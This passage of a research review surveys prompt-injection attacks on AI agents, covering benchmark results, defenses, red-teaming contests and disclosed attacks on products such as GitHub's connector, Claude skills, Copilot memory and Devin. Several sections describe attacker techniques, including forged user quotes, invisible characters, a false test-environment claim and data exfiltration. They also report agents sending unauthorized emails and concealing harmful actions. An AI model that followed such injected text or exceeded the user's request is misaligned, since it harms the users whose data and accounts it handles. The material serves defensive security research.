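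Defenses that fix the agent's plan in advance benefit in a similar way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. A defense that failed all six would lose about six percentage points of utility.

They designed AgentDyn so that every task requires such changes and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. A shop may tell the agent to fetch a one-time password from the user's inbox, or a code repository may reject a change until the agent downloads the latest version. The benchmark has 60 user tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, with 28 attacker goals and 560 attacked cases. On web pages, the attacker can write only in an advertisement, not in the site's own text. These are the results for GPT-4o, except that Meta SecAlign is a separate model:

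| Defense | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI detector | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
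| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

Most of the low attack success rates come from agents that can barely complete their tasks. PIGuard's training against over-defense focused on harmless sentences that contain suspicious words, but here it had to accept real instructions. Prompt Guard 2 did well when there was no attack, but when there was one, it discarded the whole tool result, including the information the agent needed.

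The system-level defenses failed for reasons unrelated to training data. The tool filter removed tools before the agent could know it would need them, CaMeL couldn't plan steps that depended on what it would read later, and Progent had trouble setting permissions for more than 30 tools. These designs suit tasks that an agent can plan in advance, and it is plausible, but not proven, that AgentDojo's tasks encouraged them.

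AgentDyn differs from AgentDojo in several ways, including longer tasks, more tools and more realistic page formats, so helpful instructions don't account for all of the lost utility or all of the increase in Meta SecAlign's ASR from 1.9% on AgentDojo to 9.0% on AgentDyn. Li, Wen and colleagues also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, because asking would have stopped the run. In a real product, asking may be the right response to an unexpected instruction.

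They acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models. GPT-5 Mini followed AgentDojo's "important message" template in only 0.4% of cases. They suspect that newer models have trained on such templates, but there is some evidence against this. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same template in a different set of simulated applications, and the template's ASR on the full GPT-5 model was 51.5%.

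### Over-defense does not prove missed attacks

A defense may catch nearly every attack but also reject many harmless inputs. In Fomin's tests, Deepset's detector caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. Protect AI's detector flagged only 4.2% of harmless texts but missed most indirect injections, catching 8% of them.

To show that a shortcut lets attacks through, an evaluator has to remove the surface feature from an attack while keeping its goal. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand in *CoDeL* so that each reads like part of an ordinary workflow and the harmful action comes several tool calls later. They kept the goal, the location of the text and the targeted tool the same.

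After the attacks were rewritten, the number that succeeded out of 48 rose from 3 to 10 against Meta SecAlign and from 7 to 16 against PIGuard. Against TSGuard, which checks proposed tool calls, it rose from 4 to 26, barely better than with no defense. The rewriting may also have made the attacks more persuasive, so the lost cues may not explain the whole increase. But the low success rates of the original attacks clearly depended partly on how those attacks were written.

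A convincing test of whether a defense responds to intent needs harmless and harmful texts, each with and without a suspicious feature. Harmless texts with the feature reveal over-defense, and harmful texts without it reveal missed attacks.

### Does broader training help?

The early defenses may have trained on too few kinds of attack, and more varied training might fix the problem. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google DeepMind tried this with Gemini 2.5. The researchers generated conversations with many tools and types of private data. They then ran several automated searches for attacks that worked, and had a language model expand the results into thousands of varied examples. For each example, they produced a response that ignored the attack and completed the user's request, and trained Gemini on these responses.

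The training data included attacks through an email tool but none through a calendar tool. The researchers then ran new searches against the trained model. In each case, the attacker wanted the user's passport number:

| Tool | Search method | ASR on Gemini 2.0 | ASR on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | Language model writes and prunes variants | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | One model writes, another criticizes | 66.2% | 40.8% |
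| Email | Random tokens added to a request | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (held out) | Language model writes and prunes variants | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | One model writes, another criticizes | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Random tokens added to a request | 98.6% | 0% |

The average drop is about 47 percentage points, but it differs greatly between the methods. Attacks with random tokens almost stopped working, even through the calendar tool, but the best attack in ordinary language still succeeded nearly every time through that tool.

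Attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0 made Gemini 2.5 look much more robust. On 1,799 prompts with these older attacks, using five tools that were not in the training data, the ASR fell from 92% to 18%. Google's researchers say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had tested only these attacks. Adding a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, cut the 94.6% ASR to 6.2%. On Gemini 2.0, the warning alone had left an ASR of 10.8%.

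These results can't isolate the effect of the training because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. An experiment by Mou and colleagues shows why such differences matter. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on three styles of injection and tested it on three others. The ASR fell from 37.2% to 26.9%, but it also fell to 28.8% in a version trained only on ordinary tasks, so training on attacks contributed less than two percentage points of the drop.

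Training on the attack styles helped more on AgentDojo, where the attack success rate was 27.1% after training on ordinary tasks and 18.3% after training that included all six styles. But one of those styles closely copies AgentDojo's template, so the drop is weaker evidence that the model can resist unfamiliar attacks.

OpenAI reported more encouraging results in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026), which trained GPT-5 Mini to resolve conflicts between instructions from sources with different levels of authority. During training, another language model kept revising its attacks against the current version of GPT-5 Mini. Some tasks looked forbidden but were harmless, such as revealing a password that the developer had said was not confidential, and refusing these counted as a failure. This discourages the model from learning to refuse whenever a password comes up.

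After training, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 63.8% to 88.2% when people adapted their attacks to it. It did not become noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests. In ordinary chat, its answers beat those of OpenAI's older model o1 66% of the time, down from 71%. The training tasks were simple, such as keeping a PIN secret, so the improvement carried over to other tasks. However, Guo and colleagues used fixed attacks to test prompt injection on agents, and the result from human attackers doesn't show how the model would do as an agent against an adaptive search.

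Other groups train against attackers that change. In CoDeL, Yang and colleagues search after each round for attacks that still work, favoring those whose harmful effect comes late. This reduced the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%. In CoER, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) train the model against earlier versions of the attacker as well as the latest one.

To provide good evidence that a defense generalizes, a study would need to leave a whole kind of attack out of training and then run an adaptive search for attacks of that kind. It would also need a comparison model with the same ordinary training but no attacks, and harmless inputs that resemble the omitted attacks. Each study here includes only some of these elements, and they hold out tools, wordings or styles of instruction, but not task tampering. A false refund policy need not conflict with any instruction, so a model could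 learn to resolve every conflict between instructions correctly and still pay the inflated refund.

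## What human attackers and disclosed attacks show

Most of the attacks discussed so far came from templates or automated searches. People have also attacked agents in red-teaming exercises, where the organizers set the goals and count the attempts, and security researchers have attacked commercial products with goals they chose themselves. Red-teaming mainly exposes effort gaps. Attacks on products are better at exposing coverage gaps, but they provide little evidence of how often an attack works.

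### A government test on AgentDojo

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a test of an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model, released in October 2024, was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks and did much better than the previous version of Sonnet.

CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office suite's user tasks and tested them on tasks they had set aside. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack had an ASR of 11%, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks were written for office tasks but also worked in the banking, travel and Slack applications.

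The model was the same in both cases, so the 11% was low because less effort had gone into the attacks. Someone who compared the two versions of Sonnet using only the older attacks would have correctly concluded that the newer one was better, but greatly overestimated its security.

CAISI also looked at five attacker goals separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to emailing the user's five largest files to an outsider, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average ASR was 57%, but the rates for individual goals differed widely. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer, worked more often than average. Stealing files worked less often, but a single success would do far more damage than sending a harmless email.

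When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.57$ and $k = 25$, this is almost exactly 100%. The actual figure was 80%, which means that the chance of success varied widely between attacks. Some attacks that failed the first time succeeded when repeated, while others kept failing. Even 25 failures in a row don't prove that an attack can't work, since one with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail all 25 times about 7% of the time.

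### A contest with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan, which runs public contests in attacking AI systems, organized a much larger exercise with CAISI, the UK institute and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. At least one attack succeeded against every model, which CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also emphasizes.

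The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, the user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker can write part of a marketing email and wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The organizers chose harmful actions related to what the agent was already doing, so the attackers' goals are more relevant to the user's task than most of AgentDojo's.

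To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to cause the harmful action and also leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Code checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. The results for the most and least robust models show how much depends on what one counts:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts that caused the harmful action, concealed or not | about 2% | about 16% |
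| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Successful attempts, tool use | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| Successful attempts, computer use | 1.1% | 16.2% |

(The first four scenarios served as a trial round, and Dziemian and colleagues left them out of these results. The 2% for Opus follows from its ASR and the share of its harmful actions that also passed the judge.)

In the contest, 0.5% of attempts against Opus succeeded, but participants eventually broke 35% of the scenarios. The lower figure includes the many attempts participants made while still working out how to attack. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of over 300 per scenario. If each had had the same 0.5% chance of success, we would expect only about seven of the 37 scenarios to remain unbroken, but 24 did. Participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, which may explain some of this gap, but the gap also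 suggests that Opus was much more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others.

Across all models, the attack success rate was 4.8% for tool use, 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding, but not every model followed this order. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly twice as vulnerable when it operated a computer as when it called tools, so a developer who tested only tool calling would have missed the more dangerous setting. Opus was also more vulnerable in computer use, but only about 60 attacks on it succeeded in total, so that difference is less certain. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have been harder for attackers because the scenarios started from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training.

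Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action to cause, which real attackers seldom do. But the rates are not an upper bound on how often an attacker could cause harm, because an attack counted as a success only if the agent also concealed it. An agent that sends the user's files to an outsider and then mentions it has still caused harm, and between half and three quarters of the harmful actions by these two models didn't count because the agent failed to conceal them. An attacker who worked harder could also do better than the participants did.

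Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, argues that even 0.5% is a serious risk because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. That is true if many of those inputs are attacks by people as well informed as the participants. But the 0.5% is a rate per attempted attack, and most emails are not attacks, so multiplying it by the number of inputs would greatly exaggerate the expected number of successful attacks.

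Ten of the 13 models ran with reasoning turned off so they could be compared fairly with models that had none. This probably made some of them easier to attack. When the organizers later reran attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% with it. The models are also from 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan has held the contest five more times since its first round in late 2025, most recently in August 2026.

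### Attacks on strong models transfer better

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Only 2.5% worked on Opus, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open model. Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, was much more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 16% of the attacks working.

How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had originally broken. Attacks that had broken Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, 25% to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models, but only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none worked on Opus. A benchmark built from attacks that broke a weak model can therefore make a strong model look immune.

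Dziemian and colleagues conclude that attacks that can beat strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. This may be right, but the choice of scenarios could also explain the result. The rerun included only 44 Opus attacks, all from the 13 scenarios in which anyone had beaten Opus. If those scenarios were easier to attack on every model, the attacks would transfer well even if their wording were nothing special. Separating the two explanations would require comparing attacks from the same scenarios.

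A family of 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one participant, is better evidence of shared weaknesses. The participant told the agent that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel, and the attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single person with a good idea can therefore noticeably change the results of a contest with hundreds of participants.

The public release from this contest is a much easier test than the contest itself. Dziemian and colleagues published the scenarios and the scoring code, but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen3 VL and failed to transfer to any closed model. Withholding the rest was responsible, since they could help real attackers. But because of this selection, the closed models from the contest would look nearly perfect against the published set, and researchers can learn much about them only by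 writing new attacks or requesting access to the full set.

### 208,095 texts and four scenarios

LLMail-Inject has more attack texts than any other dataset discussed here. It comes from a contest, organized by Microsoft and others, in which participants sent emails to a simulated email assistant and tried to get it to send an unauthorized message. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 461,640 submissions from 839 participants over two phases, with 208,095 texts left after duplicates were removed.

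All these texts target one tool, which sends email. In two of the four scenarios, the user wants a summary of recent messages, and in the other two, the user asks about a particular topic. In three scenarios, the attacker wants the assistant to send the same kind of message, a fixed word to a fixed address. In the fourth, the attacker wants it to send out a profit forecast from another email. The first phase had 40 levels, but these came from combining the four scenarios with five defense setups and two models.

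The texts are varied. Abdelnabi and colleagues sorted them into 500 groups by wording, and even the largest groups had only about 1,000 to 3,000 texts each. Some texts were written to look like messages from a colleague who needed a favor, while others used encodings or imitated the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. In the second phase, a filter blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks, so participants had to find new wordings.

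This variety makes LLMail-Inject a much harder test of detectors than a few templates would be. The classifiers that read only the text caught 60% to 68% of attacks. A language model acting as judge caught 99.4%, and attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to get past it as to get past the classifiers. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest attacks on Meta SecAlign, 32% succeeded, compared with less than 5% of attacks on earlier benchmarks.

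Attacks that evaded detectors were less effective, as with AutoDojo's attacks on PIGuard. They were considerably worse at triggering the email tool than the attacks that detectors caught. About 29,000 of the texts triggered the tool, but only about 3,000 did so without being caught.

But varied wording doesn't widen the range of attacker goals being tested. If an attacker had planted a false profit forecast and the assistant had repeated it to the user, the contest would have counted the attack as a failure because the assistant sent no email.

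The contest attacks can still be useful in other settings. Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted them and got success rates of 37% on a simple coding agent and 28% to 45% on file-management tasks. In each case the attacker wanted an unauthorized action, as in the contest, so the results are evidence that ways of persuading a model carry over to new tools, but not that the contest covered task tampering.

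### Six attacks on real products

Security researchers who attack products don't have to accept a benchmark's goals or its definition of success. Chang and colleagues selected six of their published attacks to illustrate different parts of the nine-dimension taxonomy:

| Target | What the attack did | Property that common benchmarks rarely test |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's connector for agents | A public bug report led an agent to publish data from private repositories | The harm arises within the work the user requested |
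| Claude with an added skill | Invisible text in a trusted instruction file led Claude to run a command | Hidden text in a trusted source |
| AI applications in Apple's Terminal | A spreadsheet cell led a model to write text that leaked other customers' data | A condition, and harm through output alone |
| Claude operating a computer | A PDF of setup instructions contained a disguised destructive command | Text that needs decoding |
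| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A document planted a rule in memory that leaked secrets from later conversations | A condition and a lasting change to the agent |
| Devin, a coding agent | Two web pages together led the agent to put its files on the internet | An attack in several pieces |

The GitHub attack most resembles an ordinary benchmark case because it uses a single visible, readable instruction from an outsider. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who asks an agent to look at the open issues in a public repository. One issue contains the injection, and the agent, which can also read the user's private repositories, copies information from them into a public proposal for a code change. In the demonstration, an agent using Claude 4 Opus leaked the user's salary and plans to move to South America. Every tool worked as intended, and reading repositories and proposing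 changes are normal parts of resolving an issue. A list of permitted tools would therefore have had little effect unless it also limited which repositories the agent could read.

Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't solve this by changing its connector, because the problem is how the agent combines public and private data. It recommends limiting each session to one repository and offers a product that can enforce this. A few months later, GitHub (2025) announced that the connector would scan tool calls involving public repositories for credentials such as access tokens. That blocks one of the most damaging kinds of leak, but the scan would presumably miss private data that isn't a credential, such as a salary.

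The attack on Claude's skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular type of work, exploited the user's trust. In *Scary Agent Skills*, on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger shows how he added instructions in invisible characters to a copy of a legitimate skill from OpenAI's collection. Someone reviewing the file would see nothing wrong, but Claude could read the added text. When Rehberger tried again on February 10, 2026, Claude Code detected the characters and refused, though he didn't know whether this was a deliberate fix. The web version of Claude had no such protection for skills at about that time.

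In the Terminal attack, the model can leak data without calling any tool. It writes special characters that the program displaying its output interprets as a command to look up an internet address. The address contains the stolen data, so whoever runs the server at that address receives it. Rehberger had demonstrated the method in 2024, in Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa*, using a flaw that another researcher had made public the year before. Security Arsenal's *macOS Terminal ANSI Escape Code DNS Exfiltration* (2026) reports that Apple has patched Terminal, though this is a security company's account, not Apple's. A benchmark or defense that checks only tool calls would miss the attack.

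In the attack on Claude's computer use, the user asked Claude to follow the setup instructions in a PDF, so Claude was supposed to take instructions from the document. Claude rejected a destructive command written in plain text. HiddenLayer, the security company that found the attack, then encoded the command, but Claude still hesitated. It complied after HiddenLayer also added a claim that the computer was a test environment. Chang and colleagues use this case as their example of text that needs decoding, but it shows at least as clearly that a false claim about the circumstances can determine whether an attack succeeds.

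The Devin attack depended on a built-in tool that exposes a program on Devin's machine to the internet. Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* reports that Devin could use this tool without human approval. The first of the two web pages only had Devin start a local server, a routine step in software development, and the second had it use the tool.

### What it means to fix a prompt injection

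The Copilot attack took the most steps. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a user who asks for a summary of a document about Albert Einstein and gets a normal one, which ends with a question about whether it was helpful. Answering either yes or no triggers the planted instruction, and Copilot saves a rule to its memory. Under that rule, whenever the user mentions a password in a later conversation, Copilot displays a small web page that loads a font from the attacker's server, with the password included in the font's address.

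Rehberger reported the font problem to Microsoft in October 2025. Microsoft reported the memory attack fixed in December and closed the route through the font in March 2026. The fixes probably give different kinds of protection. If Copilot can no longer load fonts from arbitrary servers, rewording the injection won't reopen that route. Rehberger suspects that the memory fix consists of more training and filters on incoming text. If so, it has the same weakness as the detectors and trained models in the benchmarks, and retesting it with the original document wouldn't show whether a reworded one would work.

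The same distinction applies to the other cases. Apple's patch should protect users against that method regardless of what a model writes, while Claude's refusal depends on recognizing the invisible characters. A vendor can truthfully call both problems fixed, much as two defenses can both have an attack success rate of zero on a static test.

### What prizes and disclosures leave out

Contest participants work toward whatever the rules reward. LLMail-Inject awarded points for difficult levels and for solving them early, and Gray Swan's contest offered $40,000 in prizes for harmful actions that the organizers chose. A participant who found a different way to hurt the user would have gained nothing by submitting it. Neither contest penalized failed attempts, whereas a failed attack on a company might alert its security staff. Contests therefore encourage people to try many unlikely ideas,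 which lowers the ASR per attempt but makes it more likely that somebody finds a working attack, as in the AgentDojo contest that Nasr and colleagues ran.

Researchers who disclose attacks on products have a reason to look for something new, because another plain instruction in an email would attract little attention. They also need only one success and rarely report how many attempts failed. Four of the six attacks come from Rehberger's blog, so the selection partly reflects one researcher's interests. Two of the attacks were helped by permissive settings. In the skill attack, the user had turned on automatic approval for commands. In the GitHub attack, Claude Desktop would by default have asked the user to confirm the tool calls, though Invariant Labs says many users choose to approve everything in advance.

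A single working demonstration is enough to expose a coverage gap, but the limited evidence on frequency suggests that criminals were not yet using these methods widely. After developing the skill attack, Rehberger scanned OpenAI's skills and a large public collection for invisible text and found no hidden instructions that looked malicious. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists the Copilot flaw as not exploited, although Microsoft rated its severity as critical. However, attacks could have gone unnoticed. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to Copilot's memory left no entries in the audit log, so a company would have struggled to discover afterwards that a document had planted a rule there.

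## Whether any list of attack types can be complete

Benchmark audits and attacks on real products keep revealing types of attack that earlier lists left out. The lists may simply be unfinished, but *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that a fully autonomous agent will always fall for some attacks or refuse some legitimate requests, because the two can look identical to the agent.

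### Contextual integrity

Their argument starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. It holds that whether information is appropriate to share depends on the norms of the setting. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) gives the example of medical details, which are appropriate to share with a health app but not with a restaurant-booking service.

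Each norm has five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply them to an agent's actions as well as to disclosures. One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of the department has approved it. For that email, the parameters are roughly these:

| Parameter | Question | In the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is making the request? | An employee, or someone posing as one |
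| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The person who would receive the money |
| Subject | Whose information or interests are at stake? | The department that would pay |
| Information type | What would the agent disclose or do? | Process a refund |
| Transmission principle | What authorizes it? | The department head's approval |

The agent should process the refund if the department head really approved it, but not if the sender invented the approval. The email contains no hidden command, so a defense that looks for one won't flag it. A defense that stops outside content from influencing the agent at all would block the refund even when the approval is real.

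Many familiar attacks also fit this scheme. A fake system tag gives a false sender, and an attacker who tells the agent to disregard its earlier instructions claims authority they don't have. An agent that gets all five parameters right still has to judge whether the action is legitimate, for example whether it serves the user's interests. An attacker can try to manipulate that judgment too, for instance by claiming that an important client will leave unless the agent replies at once.

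### The impossibility argument

The argument's premises are that an attacker can always assert a context in which the action would be appropriate, such as a prior approval or a company policy, and that the agent can't verify this context when it has to decide. It follows that any fixed rule for such claims will lead to mistakes. If the agent accepts them, it will act on false ones, and if it rejects them, it will block legitimate requests.

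Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a formal version in an appendix. Suppose an action is appropriate in one situation and part of an attack in another, and the agent observes exactly the same things in both. It must then act with the same probability $p$ in both, so its two error rates add up to one:

$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{acts in the attack}} + \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{blocks the legitimate request}} = 1$$

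At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more, and an agent that always makes the same choice is always wrong in one of the two situations.

The proof is correct but very simple, and it assumes the hard part, that such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish this for every deployment and that additional verification can remove the ambiguity. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents become more autonomous, which is plausible, but they don't prove it.

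Two other impossibility results concern the design of the model or its defense. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that a model that processes instructions and data in the same internal representation can't guarantee from within that the two stay separate. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns wrappers that rewrite prompts before the model sees them. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it can't make every output safe. The proof doesn't cover systems that can reject a prompt outright. Neither result rules out useful partial defenses. A different kind of model might avoid both problems, but even a flawless reasoner would lack the evidence it needs to solve the one Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe.

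### Emails that differ in one clause

To test current defenses, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of professional emails that differed in only one clause. In one version, the clause claimed or implied that the user's email assistant was already authorized to reply. In the other, it typically said that a reply from the assistant would be fine.

They first ran two of Meta's detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on the emails alone. They used AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in Fomin's tests, to score how well each detector ranked authority-claiming emails above neutral ones. Guessing would score 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

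A detector trained on false claims of authority could probably do better, but telling the two versions apart wouldn't settle whether the agent may reply. That depends on the user's request, which the detectors didn't receive.

They then gave the emails to Llama 3.3 70B and to Meta SecAlign, which is the same model with extra training to resist injections. In half of the tests the user had asked only for something like a summary, so the agent should never have sent an email. These are the shares of cases in which it did:

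| User's request | Email | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Read only | Claims authorization | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies allowed | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies allowed | Claims authorization | 97.7% | 99.8% |

When the email falsely claimed authorization, Meta SecAlign sent unauthorized replies 88.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the original Llama model. The false claim raised the rate by only about three percentage points for Meta SecAlign and four for Llama, because Meta SecAlign also replied to most of the neutral emails and Llama to about half. The results are therefore weak evidence that claims of authority deceive models, but good evidence that neither model respected the limits of the user's request and that the security training made this worse.

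The security training also made Meta SecAlign less likely to report attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested it and Llama on 4,300 attacks from LLMail-Inject, telling both models to report suspicious content. Neither model sent an email, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the attacks and Meta SecAlign only 54.6%.

### A search for convincing contexts

The stronger evidence for the argument comes from an adaptive attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another instance of the same model wrote emails meant to make sending a reply seem appropriate when the user had asked only for something like a summary. After each failed attempt, a judge model reported whether the agent had treated the claimed authorization as the user's own words or as the sender's assertion, and the attacker revised the email. The attacker ran three independent searches of up to 15 attempts for each of the 150 scenarios.

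The search succeeded in 145 of the scenarios (96.7%), while the original authority-claiming emails had succeeded in one (0.67%).

Persistence explains only part of the difference, since the attacker's first email already worked 61.4% of the time. The attacker's instructions recommended forging an earlier message from the user and quoting it in the email thread. The original emails shown in the paper only claim that an approval or policy exists. In one scenario, the agent recognized an original email as an injection, but after reading a forged quote, it said the user had explicitly stated the same permission.

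Without further changes, the best of these emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. They probably transferred so well because none of the agents had a way to check whether the user had written the quoted message.

Any sent email counted as a success, even a harmless acknowledgment, so the 96.7% is not a rate of serious harm. The system prompt also told the agent to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the user first, which removed the easiest way to check.

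There is less evidence that attackers can succeed by manipulating the agent's judgment of what is legitimate. When the attacker could only argue that a reply would serve the user, and was not supposed to invent approvals, it rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate against GPT-5.2 was 79.0%, but it often invented approvals anyway, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat this result as qualitative.

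### What an agent can verify

The premise that the agent can't verify the context is the weaker of the two. For example, an assistant with access to the user's sent mail could look for the quoted message. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention digital signatures, outside records and asking the user as ways to verify context, but reply that attackers can invent an unlimited range of contexts, while each method covers only some of them.

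But a system doesn't have to check every claim if it requires proof of authorization before it acts. In the design of *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026), only signed instructions can authorize an action, however persuasive any unsigned text is. To get an unauthorized action approved, an attacker would have to forge a signature or break the hash function that protects the signed text. The drawback is that the department head's genuine approval has no effect unless it is signed.

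*HDP* (2026) cites a survey in which only one of 30 deployed agent systems signed its requests. The paper proposes signed records of what a person has delegated to an agent. Because these records don't stop a model from following injected text, it presents them as a way to establish accountability afterwards.

A signature also doesn't establish that the signer had any right to make the claim. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studied agents that choose between two software packages. The publisher of one package falsely states in its own description that the rival is no longer actively developed, or makes a similar claim about it. The attack worked in all 72 cases without a defense and in 69 when the listing carried a valid signature. In half of the replies, the agent cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

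They solve this by checking *standing*, whether the speaker is entitled to make a claim about that subject. A publisher may describe its own package but has no standing to declare a competitor's package abandoned. The software registry already records who published each description, so the system can check standing without verifying the claim. Zhang and colleagues used a similar idea of authority to define injection.

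The standing check flagged all 72 attacks and only 0.9% of 645 natural pairs of listings. An attacker who knew how it worked changed 1.7% of the agent's decisions by rewording claims. However, the check relies on a language model to extract the claims from the text, and the model can make mistakes. The check also permits lies publishers tell about their own packages and misses planted advice about which criteria the agent should use.

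An agent can also learn from experience what the user has delegated. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this in 300 scenarios in which a person with some delegated authority asked for something beyond it. Without history, three models complied in 30% to 36% of cases. After handling one to ten legitimate requests from the same person, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 7.0% of cases, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 in about 24%. However, an attacker who can influence the early interactions might use them to make later requests seem normal.

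### Limiting harm without recognizing the attack

When verification fails, a system can still limit the effects of a false claim. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

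Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. In one of the designs, an isolated model reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can at most get itself included in the email, which the attacker could also achieve by replacing it with a real invoice. This limit holds for any wording of the attack, including ones nobody has thought of.

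Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare limits on actions to a reference monitor, a 1970s security concept for a component that checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough to verify. In their test of Progent with a small open model on AgentDojo, the defense cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handwritten adaptive attack reached 2.6%. They used a single attack template, so a proper search for attacks might succeed more often. They point out that these systems depend on correct trust labels, and that most treat everything the user enters as trusted, including hostile text the user pasted from elsewhere.

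Limits on actions don't refute the impossibility argument, because they prevent attacks by accepting more errors of the other kind, in which the agent ignores a legitimate instruction. For example, an agent that can't change its plan after reading outside text can't act on a genuine approval that arrives halfway through the task. CaMeL's low utility in several of the earlier tests is an extreme example. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) found a related problem when it tested 48 configurations on text that resembles instructions but that the model should treat as content. Defenses with similar hijacking rates differed in how well the model still processed that text.

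Like PACT, some of these designs leave permitted content open to tampering. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that planted text could still change what an authorized email says.

### How much the trade-off matters

The theorem doesn't take into account how costly each error is. Let $q$ be the probability that a claim is false, given everything the agent can see. If acting on a true claim brings a benefit $B$ and acting on a false one causes a loss $H$, then acting is worthwhile on average when

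$$(1-q)\,B > q\,H$$

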